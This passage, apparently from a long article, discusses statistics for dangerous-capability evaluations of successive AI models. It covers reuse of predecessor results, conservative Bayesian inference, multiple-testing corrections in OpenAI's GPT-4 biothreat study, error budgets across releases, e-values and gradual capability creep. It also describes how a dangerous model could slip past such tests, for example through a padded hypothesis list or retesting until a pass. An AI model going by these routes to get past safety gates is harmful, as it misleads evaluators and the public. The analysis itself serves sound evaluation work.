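The experiment used eight simulated models, each with its own chance of answering each of 30 questions. The researchers then randomly altered all eight to simulate updates, repeating this 50,000 times. The rankings before and after the updates were similar, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order, but the order changed in about 86% of the repetitions.

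When the updated models had taken only a few trials, adding the old results made the ranking more accurate. With 16 old trials per question, however, the old results made the ranking less accurate once more new trials had accumulated, because they still influenced the estimates when the new data would have been enough. Hariri and colleagues leave how much old data to use in practice to future work.

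If the old results make every model look slightly too weak, they may still rank the models correctly, but they could put several on the wrong side of a capability threshold. The simulated updates were also about as likely to make a model worse as better. Real developers release updates they expect to be improvements, so old results used without adjustment will tend to understate what the new model can do.

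### The worst prior that fits the evidence

All of these methods need a complete prior, with a probability for every range of success rates. Twenty trials of a different model hardly justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which engineers use to assess safety-critical software such as nuclear reactor shutdown systems, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. The assessor then reports the result from the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

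Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the basic theorem. In their field a "failure" is the harmful event, so it corresponds to a success on the hazardous task here. Suppose an evaluator is θ sure that a model's success rate is at most 1%, has no other prior beliefs, and wants to show that the rate is at most 10%. For a clean record, the worst prior places probability θ at exactly 1% and the rest just above 10%. Among the rates that satisfy the stated belief, 1% gains the least support from clean trials. Among the dangerous rates, one just above the threshold is the hardest to rule out. After n clean trials, the greatest possible probability of danger is

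(1 − θ)0.9ⁿ / [(1 − θ)0.9ⁿ + θ × 0.99ⁿ].

To bring this to 5% or below, the evaluator needs 46 clean trials if θ is 20%, 31 if it is 50%, and 17 if it is 80%.

An evaluator who states only part of a prior needs more trials from the new model. For the predecessor that had no successes in 20 trials, the full beta prior built from that record required only 8 clean trials. That prior implies a 19% probability that the rate is at most 1%, and an evaluator who keeps only this belief needs 47 clean trials. Adding a second belief from the same prior, an 89% probability that the rate is at most 10%, lowers the number to 21. Much of the reduction in trials from full borrowing therefore came from the shape of the beta curve, which nobody had tested.

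Testing can help only if the evaluator already has some reason to think that the rate is well below the threshold. If the evaluator says only that the rate is 89% likely to be at most 10%, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts 89% of the probability at the 10% threshold and the other 11% just above it. No number of clean trials can distinguish these two rates, so the probability of danger stays at 11%.

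Under CBI, a single success means that many more trials are needed. In the example with θ at 50%, the worst-case assumption is that a safe model has a success rate of zero, so one success would rule that model out and leave no confidence that the model being tested is safe. To avoid this, the assessor must also state a lowest plausible rate. If that is 0.1%, the evaluator needs 74 trials with one success, compared with 31 with none. Salako and Zhao similarly find that confidence is very sensitive to failures and that each one greatly increases the testing required.

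The worst prior for a record with one success is therefore quite different from the worst prior for a record with none. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe CBI's conservatism as relative, since the worst prior depends on the data, the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. An evaluator who switches from "the success rate is at most 10%" to "the next hundred attempts will all fail" has to find the worst prior again. As the evaluator states increasingly detailed beliefs, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

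CBI can also account for doubts about whether trials are independent. Salako and Zhao use a statistical model in which one harmful event changes the chance of another on the next trial. If an AI model succeeds at a harmful task on 10% of trials overall, but half of its successes are immediately followed by another, it has an 18% chance of no successes in 29 trials, compared with 4.7% if trials are independent. When successes can cluster like this, a clean record may mean only that the test never reached a cluster. Salako and Zhao find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can even lose confidence as clean trials accumulate, and that in some cases a record with a few harmful events is more reassuring than one with none.

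### When a new system replaces an old one

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended CBI to the case closest to successive AI models, in which a new safety system replaces an old one in the same plant. The assessor has some confidence, c, that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's.

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 1 − (0.90 − 0.01) × 0.999, or about 11%. It is this high because the stated beliefs allow an 11% chance that the new system fails every time. Tests without failures soon make that very unlikely, and after 1,000 of them the worst-case figure falls to 0.104%. More tests can never bring it below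 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs still allow both systems to fail on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. To go lower, the assessor needs evidence that the old system might fail much less often than that, or even be free of faults.

The most useful result, from Littlewood and colleagues, applies when the assessor has a complete probability distribution for the old system's failure rate and is certain that the new system is no worse. They prove that using the old distribution as the prior for the new system is optimistic, although it looks cautious.

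The reason is the same one that made the predecessor's 2 in 20 so damaging. A terrible system soon fails in testing, but a new system that improves on it may be just good enough to pass the tests while still being bad. Being certain that the new system is "no worse" doesn't rule this out. In one of the paper's examples, the worst-case expected failure probability after 100,000 clean tests is 2.6 in 100,000. Using the old distribution as the prior would give about a third of that, 0.9 in 100,000.

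CBI therefore doesn't reliably reduce the number of tests needed. In another example, an assessor who is 90% sure that the new system is no worse needs 100,000 tests without a failure to claim a failure probability of 1.14 in 10,000, while a classical calculation at 99% confidence needs 40,394. An assessor who is certain needs 100,000 to claim 2.6 in 100,000, while the classical calculation needs about 175,000. The comparison is rough, because CBI limits an expected value here and the classical calculation gives a confidence bound. Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers as illustrations and knew of no real assessment in which anyone had quantified c.

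They discuss where such confidence could come from and how it could be misplaced. A better component can make a whole system worse if the component's specification was wrong. The same mathematics covers an unchanged system moved to a new environment. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new flight conditions would be no more demanding. Giving an unchanged AI model new tools would raise a similar question.

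The main difficulty with successive AI models is that a better model usually succeeds more often, including on hazardous tasks, whereas Littlewood and colleagues call a new system better if it fails less often. An evaluator would therefore have little confidence that the new model's success rate on such a task is no higher than the old one's. If the old rate were known to be 0.1% and that confidence were only 10%, the worst-case expected rate for the new model before testing would be 90%.

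If the evaluator is instead sure that the new model is at least as capable as its predecessor, only evidence that the predecessor is dangerous carries over. A predecessor with 2 successes in 20 has a 65% probability of being above the 10% threshold (starting from a uniform prior), so the new model has at least that probability before it is tested. A predecessor with no successes doesn't limit how capable the new model could be, because the evaluator's belief sets no limit on how much capability can grow.

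To use a reassuring result, the evaluator has to supply such a limit. Suppose success rates can at most triple from one model to the next. The 0-in-20 predecessor has a 19% probability of a rate of at most 1%, so its successor has at least a 19% probability of a rate of at most 3%. If the evaluator relies on that belief alone, the worst prior requires 59 clean trials, twice as many as the fixed-level test. If the predecessor had no successes in 200 trials, the number would fall to 15. On these assumptions, a cautious Bayesian learns very little from a short clean record but a good deal from a long one, provided someone can justify the factor of three with evidence of how much successive models differ.

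## The case for testing only a few hypotheses fixed in advance

An evaluator who uses evidence from earlier models has to defend a prior, or at least a limit on how much one model can differ from the last. A third group of evaluators would rather avoid that argument, so they test only a few hypotheses, written down before testing begins, at the conventional 5% level. They treat every other result, from the new model or its predecessors, as exploratory. Such a result may raise concern and lead to new tests, but it doesn't decide the verdict.

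"A few hypotheses" can mean a short list of outcomes, or a list of hypotheses that were about equally plausible beforehand. Every extra test is another chance to be misled by luck, and statisticians usually compensate by making each test stricter, so a short list lets each test keep most of its power. Similar plausibility helps because a pass divides the odds of danger by the same factor wherever they started. Dangers that start with similar odds therefore end with similar odds, and one fixed significance level is defensible for all of them.

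The number of hypotheses on a list doesn't determine how much they differ in plausibility. Fifty hypotheses about different measures of a single skill may all be equally plausible, while a list of two might include an ability that half of new models have and one that almost none do.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats

The best-known dispute over how many hypotheses to test concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse hazardous questions,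 while the students had the standard version.

Every participant attempted five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Graders scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they had found each task.

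Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. OpenAI compared the averages using a one-sided t-test on each metric for each task and cohort. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. But OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that metric and therefore made no correction.

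Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. OpenAI doesn't state how many it corrected for, but if it counted all 50, each test had to meet a significance level of 0.1% instead of 5%. The table shows how much corrections of different sizes weaken a study with 25 people in each arm. It uses a normal approximation and measures effects in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

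| Comparisons corrected together | Level for each test | Effect detected with 80% power | Power to detect 0.70 standard deviations | People per arm for 80% power at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.70 | 80% | 25 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.90 | 56% | 41 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.97 | 46% | 48 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 27% | 63 |

An effect of 1.11 standard deviations would put the average participant with GPT-4 above about 87% of those without it. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. More participants would have helped, but OpenAI had deliberately kept the number low, partly because each participant learns something about making biological threats. Restoring the power lost by making 50 comparisons would take about 250 people instead of 100. Testing fewer hypotheses therefore also makes the study less hazardous, because it requires fewer participants.

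Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI shouldn't have made the correction at all. Researchers use it to guard against fishing expeditions, in which someone tries many correlations without a clear hypothesis and reports the one that stands out. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and could have checked it with a single test. Marcus called this the opposite of p-hacking (trying many analyses until one looks significant), because a needless correction had hidden, probably by accident, a result that should have counted. He also thought groups of 25 were too small, and pointed out that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none.

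Marcus is right that one test could have answered the main question, but it's less clear that anyone chose that test beforehand. OpenAI lists its five metrics without naming a primary one. A reader who settles on total accuracy after seeing the results could instead have chosen completeness or the number of high scores, and could also have chosen a different cohort.

Some of his other evidence has the same weakness. Among experts, more people scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, which Marcus compares to flipping five coins and getting all tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if one group happened to contain more able participants, it would tend to do better on every task. He also highlights formulation, where 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test, a standard test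 for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. Formulation was also one of ten combinations of task and cohort, and picking it out for its striking result raises the chance of a false positive.

His proposal for the next study avoids these problems by using more experts and a single preregistered test, which the researchers would put on record before collecting data. OpenAI had already conceded part of his argument, noting that many statistical methods are designed to minimise false positives, whereas a false negative may be much more harmful when assessing a model's risk.

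### Bonferroni, Holm and fixed sequences

The Bonferroni method divides the 5% error allowance equally among the tests, so with m tests the evaluator rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 5%/m. Each true null then has at most a 5%/m probability of being falsely rejected, and these probabilities add up to at most 5%. The probability of at least one false rejection, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

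Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer nulls. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/m. If that null is rejected, the evaluator compares the next p-value with 5%/(m − 1), the one after with 5%/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first null that isn't rejected. To see why this works, suppose k of the nulls are true. When the evaluator first reaches one of them, all k are still untested, so the threshold is at most 5%/k. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the k true nulls to have a p-value of at most 5%/k, which happens no more than 5% of the time.

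In a fixed-sequence test, the evaluator orders the hypotheses before seeing any data, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that is not rejected. To make any false rejection, the evaluator must reject the first true null in the sequence, which happens with probability at most 5%.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, and the overall significance level is 0.05. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.010 for every test and rejects one null. Holm also rejects the second, because 0.011 is below its next threshold of 0.0125, but stops at the third, because 0.020 is above 0.0167. A fixed sequence tests each null at 0.05 in a preset order and stops at the first it fails to reject, so it rejects four if the evaluator happened to put 0.200 last and none if it came first.

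Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is often small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared them in simulated AI evaluations with yes-or-no scores, and found that Holm had 21.9% power to detect the best option and Bonferroni 21.0%. Both were also stricter than necessary. At the smallest sample size, 15, each method made a false rejection in only 0.2% of simulations, presumably because with so few yes-or-no scores a test's false-rejection rate can't be set close to the chosen level. An evaluator with many hypotheses and little data will gain far more by testing fewer hypotheses than by choosing a better correction.

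Testing hypotheses in a fixed sequence recovers more power, but someone has to choose the order. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trials that measure several outcomes, warns that important hypotheses far down the order might never get tested. This would be a serious problem in tests whose null hypothesis is that the model is safe. A developer could test for an implausible danger first and fail to find it, and no later result could then be declared significant.

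### Which decisions need a correction

Whether an evaluator needs any of these methods depends on the null hypothesis and on what follows from rejecting it. Suppose a developer may release a model only after rejecting the null of danger in each of five domains. The combined null is that the model is dangerous in at least one domain (a union), and the developer wants to show that it is safe in all five (an intersection). Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Each of the five tests can stay at the 5% level because a model that is dangerous in cyberattack, for example, must pass the cyberattack test to be released, and it will do so at most 5% of the time, regardless of its results in the other domains.

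The FDA applies the same reasoning to drugs that must work on every one of several endpoints. A migraine drug, for example, may have to improve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA sees no need for a correction here, but points out that the trial loses power. With two independent endpoints and 80% power for each, an effective drug succeeds on both only 64% of the time.

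With five domains, 33% of safe models would pass. In the 29-trial test from earlier sections, a model with a true success rate of 1% in every domain passes all five 23% of the time. The pass rate rises to 67% if the evaluator runs 46 trials in each domain and allows one success, and to 89% with 61 trials and two successes. These figures assume that results are independent between domains. If models that do badly on one task tend to do badly on the others, more safe models pass.

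A Bonferroni correction is unnecessary here and would make things worse. Each test would move to the 1% level and require 44 clean trials, and only 11% of these safe models would pass all five. A developer might instead want to loosen each test to recover some power. The FDA rejects this for drugs, even from 5% to 6% or 7%. In the AI case, if a model was dangerous in one domain and harmless in the other four, its chance of passing all five tests would rise by the full amount of the increase.

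The situation reverses when any single rejection of the null of safety raises an alarm. The combined null is then an intersection, that the model is safe in every domain, and the evaluator rejects it if at least one of the five tests rejects. This is a union–intersection test. Five independent tests at the 5% level produce a false alarm 23% of the time, and 50 produce one 92% of the time. Running each of the five tests at 1% brings the rate back to about 5%, but a test that would have caught a danger 80% of the time then catches it only 56% of the time.

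The 23% false-alarm rate applies to a model exactly at the boundary of all five null hypotheses. In a study like OpenAI's, that boundary is no effect, which is a realistic possibility. In a test against a capability threshold, the boundary is the threshold, and a model far below it in every domain would almost never cause a false alarm. Correcting for multiple tests would then prevent few false alarms and make real dangers easier to miss.

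OpenAI described its study as a possible "tripwire", and its test started from the assumption that there was no effect. The correction for multiple comparisons therefore guarded against false alarms but did nothing to prevent a dangerous model from being called safe. If OpenAI had started from the assumption that the model was dangerous and required evidence of safety on every task, it would have needed no correction, though with 25 people in each arm it would have struggled to rule out anything but a large effect.

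A developer may also make a separate decision in each domain, for instance by keeping biological safeguards while relaxing those against cyberattacks. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a claim about one hypothesis, based on its own test, needs no correction even if the study contains many others. Only a claim about the whole set, such as "at least one of these effects is real", needs one. This argument suits a team responsible for a single domain. A regulator responsible for all five domains may still want a correction, because a model at the threshold in every domain would have a 23% chance of losing at least one safeguard by mistake.

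The evaluator can also combine several outcomes into a single score, as in the total accuracy test that Marcus preferred. The FDA accepts that a single test of a composite endpoint needs no correction, but warns that a drug's effect may come mainly from the least important component. Total accuracy could mislead in the same way, because an extra point on ideation counts as much as one on formulation, even if ideas are plentiful and most attackers fail at formulation.

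### Arguments against correcting at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman opposed routine corrections for multiple comparisons in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), which *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls the clearest statement of the objection. He argued that reducing type I errors increases type II errors wherever an effect is real. He also rejected the premise behind the corrections, that researchers should first consider chance as the explanation for whatever they observe. In his view, empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws, and blaming chance first undermines that assumption.

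*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. In safety testing, a developer could use this to hide a danger. If the developer adds 45 measures that nobody expects to show anything to a list of five and corrects for all 50, the power to detect the effect in the table falls from 56% to 27%, yet the longer list looks more thorough to an outsider. Fixing a short list in advance removes this opportunity, and so does Rothman's policy of making no corrections.

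Andrew Frane, replying to such critics, points out that the Bonferroni method controls the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so a researcher can still draw a conclusion about each one. He is right about the mathematics, but the method still reduces power, and that loss matters more if missing a danger is the worse mistake.

Recent guidance on human studies of AI is divided on how strictly to guard against false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections for multiple testing, because a method such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report p-values both with and without correction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also favours testing few hypotheses, with one primary outcome fixed before the experiment. But it sets a significance level of 0.5% for claims of new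 effects, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. It allows a less strict level for direct replications.

That policy sets the significance level by how plausible the claim was beforehand, which is the second sense of a narrow list. It makes sense for a claim that AI improves office work. Applied to dangerous capabilities, it would make the significance level ten times stricter for the first sign of a new danger than for a repeat of an old one. With a one-sided test, researchers would need almost twice as many participants to detect the same effect. If the null hypothesis were that the model is dangerous, a 0.5% level would instead require the developer to provide stronger evidence that it is safe. The same recommendation could therefore make a safety test more lenient or more cautious, depending on the null hypothesis.

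Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose replacing corrections with a hierarchical model, which pulls each estimate towards the group average. They simulated coaching programmes in eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly, and compared every pair of schools. Conventional tests without a correction found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and 37% of all the significant differences had the wrong sign. With the hierarchical model, these figures fell to 5% and 11%. The model served much the same purpose as a correction, but it used information about how much the schools varied instead of the number of tests.

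Such a model could have estimated an overall effect on accuracy in OpenAI's study and a separate effect for each task and cohort, so OpenAI would not have needed to choose beforehand between one test and ten. Marcus reports that nine of the ten comparisons favoured GPT-4, so the overall estimate would probably have been positive.

Pooling results across capabilities can hide one that is unusually dangerous, just as pooling across models can hide a jump from one model to the next. In the real data behind the simulation, one school had an estimated gain of 28 points, and the hierarchical model reduced it to 11. That was reasonable because there was little sign that the gains differed between schools, but an AI model may be far better at cyberattacks than at biology.

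Gelman and colleagues also argue that type I errors deserve less attention because an effect is rarely exactly zero. This argument is weaker for capability thresholds, because a success rate can easily be below 10%.

They accept that correcting for multiple comparisons may be reasonable when the null hypothesis is nearly true. Their example is a claim that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They count 20 comparisons the researcher could plausibly have made, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0025. They are willing to apply it because known differences in the sex ratio are usually below one percentage point. Even these opponents of routine correction want stricter evidence for a claim that was implausible from the start. That is hard to reconcile with using one fixed significance level for every danger.

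### Dangers that are not on the list

A short list can miss a danger that nobody thought to include. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI rules. It found 9,502 questions on handling several kinds of media, such as text and images, but only 31 on offensive cyber capabilities and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. Developers also run specialised tests, but the gaps in these benchmarks show what can happen when evaluators build a list from existing tests.

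A list can also cover a single danger too narrowly. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that OpenAI had tested only one threat scenario, which might not represent the others. He also noted that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who knew almost everything could therefore score about the same as someone who knew almost nothing, and fixing the outcome in advance would not have corrected this.

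Critics who favour counting earlier evidence can go further and argue that the list of hypotheses is itself a prior, because omitting a danger has the same effect on the verdict as giving it no chance of being real. Evaluators often omit a danger because of an earlier model's record. They might drop a chemical task after a predecessor had no successes in 200 trials, and keep a cyberattack task on which it had 2 in 20. The earlier evidence then affects the verdict, but only by determining which dangers are tested. A Bayesian would at least have to state how unlikely the omitted danger was.

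Defenders can accept this and still prefer the list, because an outsider can see at once that a danger is missing from it but needs some skill to notice that a prior has made a danger almost impossible to find. The developer also does not have to write the list alone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes host a secure preregistration system in which independent reviewers check the methods before researchers collect any data. A reviewer could then ask why a danger was missing while there was still time to add it, and sensitive protocols could stay private.

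Exploratory results provide another safeguard if the evaluator follows them up with fresh data. If an evaluator screens 20 unlisted dangers at the 5% level and none is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. Retesting each significant result on new data, again at 5%, reduces the chance that any is significant in both tests to about 5%. If each test has 80% power, the evaluator detects a real danger in both 64% of the time. A more lenient screen at the 20% level, followed by a larger test with 80% power at the 1% level, raises the chance of detecting a real danger to about 76% and lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 4%.

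The second stage takes time, and the developer has to keep its protections in place until the results arrive. A retest is practical when it means running the model a few hundred more times, but much less so when it means recruiting another hundred biologists. If both stages find evidence of an unlisted danger, there would be a strong case for adding it to the list for the next model. Each release that reuses the list also tests the same hypotheses again, which adds a chance of error that a correction within a single release doesn't cover.

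## The case for one error budget across all releases

Suppose a developer releases twenty models, all exactly at the 10% threshold, and tests each one at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of these dangerous models passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same problem arises when a developer retests one model until it passes. A model at the threshold has a better than even chance of passing the 29-trial test at least once in fifteen attempts.

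A fourth group of evaluators therefore wants the probability of ever clearing a dangerous model to stay at or below 5% across the whole series, however many tests the developer runs. In the simplest version, they count the earlier tests but ignore their results, so nobody has to estimate how likely any model was to be dangerous.

### Dividing the 5%

If the developer knows there will be twenty tests, the evaluator can use the Bonferroni method and give each test a level of 0.25%. A model then needs 57 clean trials instead of 29.

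Usually nobody knows how many models there will be, but the evaluator can still fix a series of shrinking shares that never add up to more than 5%. This is the basic idea of online error control. For example, the share for test number r can be 5% × 6/(π²r²), because 1/r² summed over all r is π²/6. The last column of the table allows a few successes where that helps a safe model pass.

| Test number | Share of the 5% | Clean trials needed | Trials for at least an 80% chance of passing at a true rate of 1% |
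|---|---|---|---|
| No shared budget | 5% | 29 | 46 |
| 1 | 3.0% | 34 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 64 | 106 |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 91 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 121 | 192 |

The guarantee holds even if the twenty tests are dependent, but each must be valid given everything the developer learned from the earlier ones. If the developer trains a new model to fail last year's tasks, tests that reuse those tasks can miss a dangerous model at any significance level.

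### Stopping early

An error budget can also cover several looks at the same model. Extending the 29-trial test up to three times raised its error rate to 10.3%. Medical researchers avoid this increase with alpha-spending, which divides the 5% among the looks by a rule fixed beforehand. Alpha-spending needs a maximum sample size set in advance, as *The Safe Logrank Test* (Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) points out. If a trial reaches that maximum with a promising but inconclusive result, the researchers can't extend it without losing the 5% guarantee.

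Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets an evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator chooses two success rates, here the 10% threshold and a comfortably safe 2%, and tracks how likely the results are at 2% relative to 10%. This likelihood ratio is multiplied by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, each time the model fails the hazardous task and by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, each time it succeeds. The evaluator passes the model if the ratio reaches 20 and holds it back if the ratio falls to 0.1.

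With these limits, a model at 10% passes at most 5% of the time, and a model at 2% fails at most 10% of the time. The model at 2% needs about 53 trials on average, whereas a fixed design with similar power needs 76. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential procedure of this kind. The test gives no guarantee for true rates between 2% and 10%, and a model at 5% passes about half the time. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) notes the same lack of a guarantee between the two rates in its own version, which identifies faulty machines.

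E-values extend the same idea to tests with no planned end. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) compares it to the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large payout is a reason to doubt the null.

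Wald's ratio meets this definition. For a model at exactly 10%, the expected multiplier per trial is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2, which equals 1, and for a model at 20% it is 0.91. By Ville's inequality, the running product then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can stop or continue for any reason that depends only on past results.

Mayo thought a similar bound was too narrow to be useful because it compared just one rate with another. The bound here covers every rate from 10% upwards, and Grünwald and colleagues prove that useful e-values exist for much more general null hypotheses.

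The evidence reaches 20 after 36 trials without a success. One success divides it by five, which takes about 19 more failures to make up. The next table compares the total trials needed under three plans. The second plan divides the 5% error budget equally among four looks, a crude form of alpha-spending that a more careful calculation could improve.

| Successes so far | One look, planned in advance | Four looks at 1.25% each | E-value reaches 20 |
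|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 42 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 62 | 56 |
| 2 | 61 | 79 | 75 |
| 3 | 76 | 94 | 95 |

The test needs the seven extra clean trials because it lets the evidence recover after a success. If the evaluator bets on a rate of zero instead of 2%, each failure multiplies the evidence by 1/0.9, and it reaches 20 after 29 clean trials. But one success reduces it to zero permanently. The ordinary 29-trial test is therefore an e-value test with the riskiest possible bet.

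The choice of 2% affects power but not the error guarantee. A model with a true rate below about 5% will eventually pass. A model with a true rate of 8%, which is also safe by the example's definition, has only about a 14% chance of passing, however long the evaluator keeps testing.

### Evidence from one model doesn't clear another

A second evaluator can continue the first one's test by multiplying the two e-values. If the developer runs 20 trials without a success, the e-value is 5.5. If an outside institute then runs 16 more on the same model, also without a success, its e-value is 3.9 and the product is 21, so the model passes. Twenty such trials on the predecessor shouldn't be counted this way, because they test a different model.

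Ter Schure and colleagues state that multiplying e-values preserves the error guarantee only if all the trials test the same null hypothesis. When the e-values come from two models, the product tests the hypothesis that both are dangerous, so rejecting it shows only that at least one is safe, which may be the old one. Thirty-six clean trials of the old model would raise the product above 20 before the new model's first trial.

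If the predecessor had no successes in 20 trials, a new model would need only 16 trials without a success to pass, and a model at the threshold would pass 18.5% of the time. A Bayesian who borrows the predecessor's results may accept such an error rate because the prior justifies it, but an evaluator who multiplies the e-values has the same kind of error and no prior to justify it.

The evaluator can still use the predecessor's results to choose the bet. A bet on 2% is reasonable after a clean predecessor, but after one with 2 successes in 20 trials, the evaluator might bet on 5% instead. The new model then needs 56 clean trials for the evidence to reach 20, but a success only halves the evidence, and if the model's true rate is 5%, the evidence reaches 20 after about 180 trials on average. If the guess is poor, the test takes longer, but the error rate stays at or below 5%. *Efficient Sequential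 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses historical data in a similar way, to predict which questions a model will answer correctly and design the test around those predictions.

### Comparing each version with the last

Several recent methods use sequential tests to check whether an update has changed a model's behaviour. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) accumulates evidence through repeated bets, and its error guarantee holds whenever the auditor stops. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) tests whether accuracy has improved, worsened or changed by less than a set tolerance. An AI judge assesses every answer cheaply, and people check one question at a time until the evidence is conclusive. Each of the four one-sided tests has to reach an evidence threshold of 40 instead of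 20, because two of the null hypotheses can be true together and falsely rejecting either could lead to a wrong decision.

On MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, checking questions at random without the judge took 5.4 times as many labels as this method. Checking mainly the questions on which the judge was unsure took 9.5 times as many. When people rarely check the judge's confident answers, a single mistake found among them gets a very large weight, so every bet has to be small. The number of labels matters for capability tests in which experts grade long answers about biology or chemistry. However, Zhou and colleagues tested accuracy on ordinary questions, and their method measures change from the previous version rather than distance from a danger threshold.

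Biostatisticians have studied the problem that arises when a regulator judges each version of medical software against the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If a regulator accepts each new drug that is at most slightly worse than the previous one, small losses can add up to a large one.

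In one simulation, a manufacturer repeatedly changed a diagnostic program. Each new version lost 2.5 percentage points of either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), in alternation, and gained 1.25 points on the other. The regulator tolerated losses of up to 5 points, so each version looked acceptable compared with the previous one. After 200 rounds, sensitivity had fallen from about 0.79 to 0.72, and specificity had fallen by nearly as much.

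A policy that compared each version with every previously approved one, and limited the expected number of bad approvals, kept both measures at about 0.78. Comparing each version only with the original also worked in this simulation, but it did badly in another, where the program improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. A version could lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the original, so sensitivity ended at 0.75, compared with 0.80 under the stricter policy.

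Dangerous capabilities would creep upwards. Suppose a developer skips the full evaluation whenever a new model's success rate on the hazardous task is at most two percentage points above the last release's. A series that starts at 1% can pass 10% in five releases without breaking the rule. Two-point increases are also hard to detect. The developer would need about 600 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. Comparing each model with a fixed 10% line prevents the creep, as long as the tasks and scoring keep the same meaning. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that procedures like those of Feng and colleagues control the error rate only if the data have the same distribution throughout the period.

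### Two studies of repeated updates

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates a developer who tests many candidate updates and releases any that pass. In the largest version, all 100 candidates were harmful because each lowered the average score by 0.0205, just over the tolerance of 0.02. Testing every candidate at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of simulations. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

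The candidates' results were independent and all near the limit, which is close to the worst case for an uncorrected test. Real versions of one model tend to pass or fail together. Still, the result shows why an error budget has to cover every test, not just public releases. A developer could try 100 versions internally, release the one that passed, and truthfully say that it had passed a test at the 5% level. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues allow the developer to choose one candidate using separate data, freeze it, and test it once at the full 5%.

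They found an even larger difference between the two nulls in a simulation with 32 separate requirements, one of which the update violated. A rule that released the update unless the data showed harm released it 99.7% of the time, while a rule that required evidence of no unacceptable loss released it 2.6% of the time. Dividing the 5% error budget made the first rule more dangerous, because each test for harm then needed stronger evidence.

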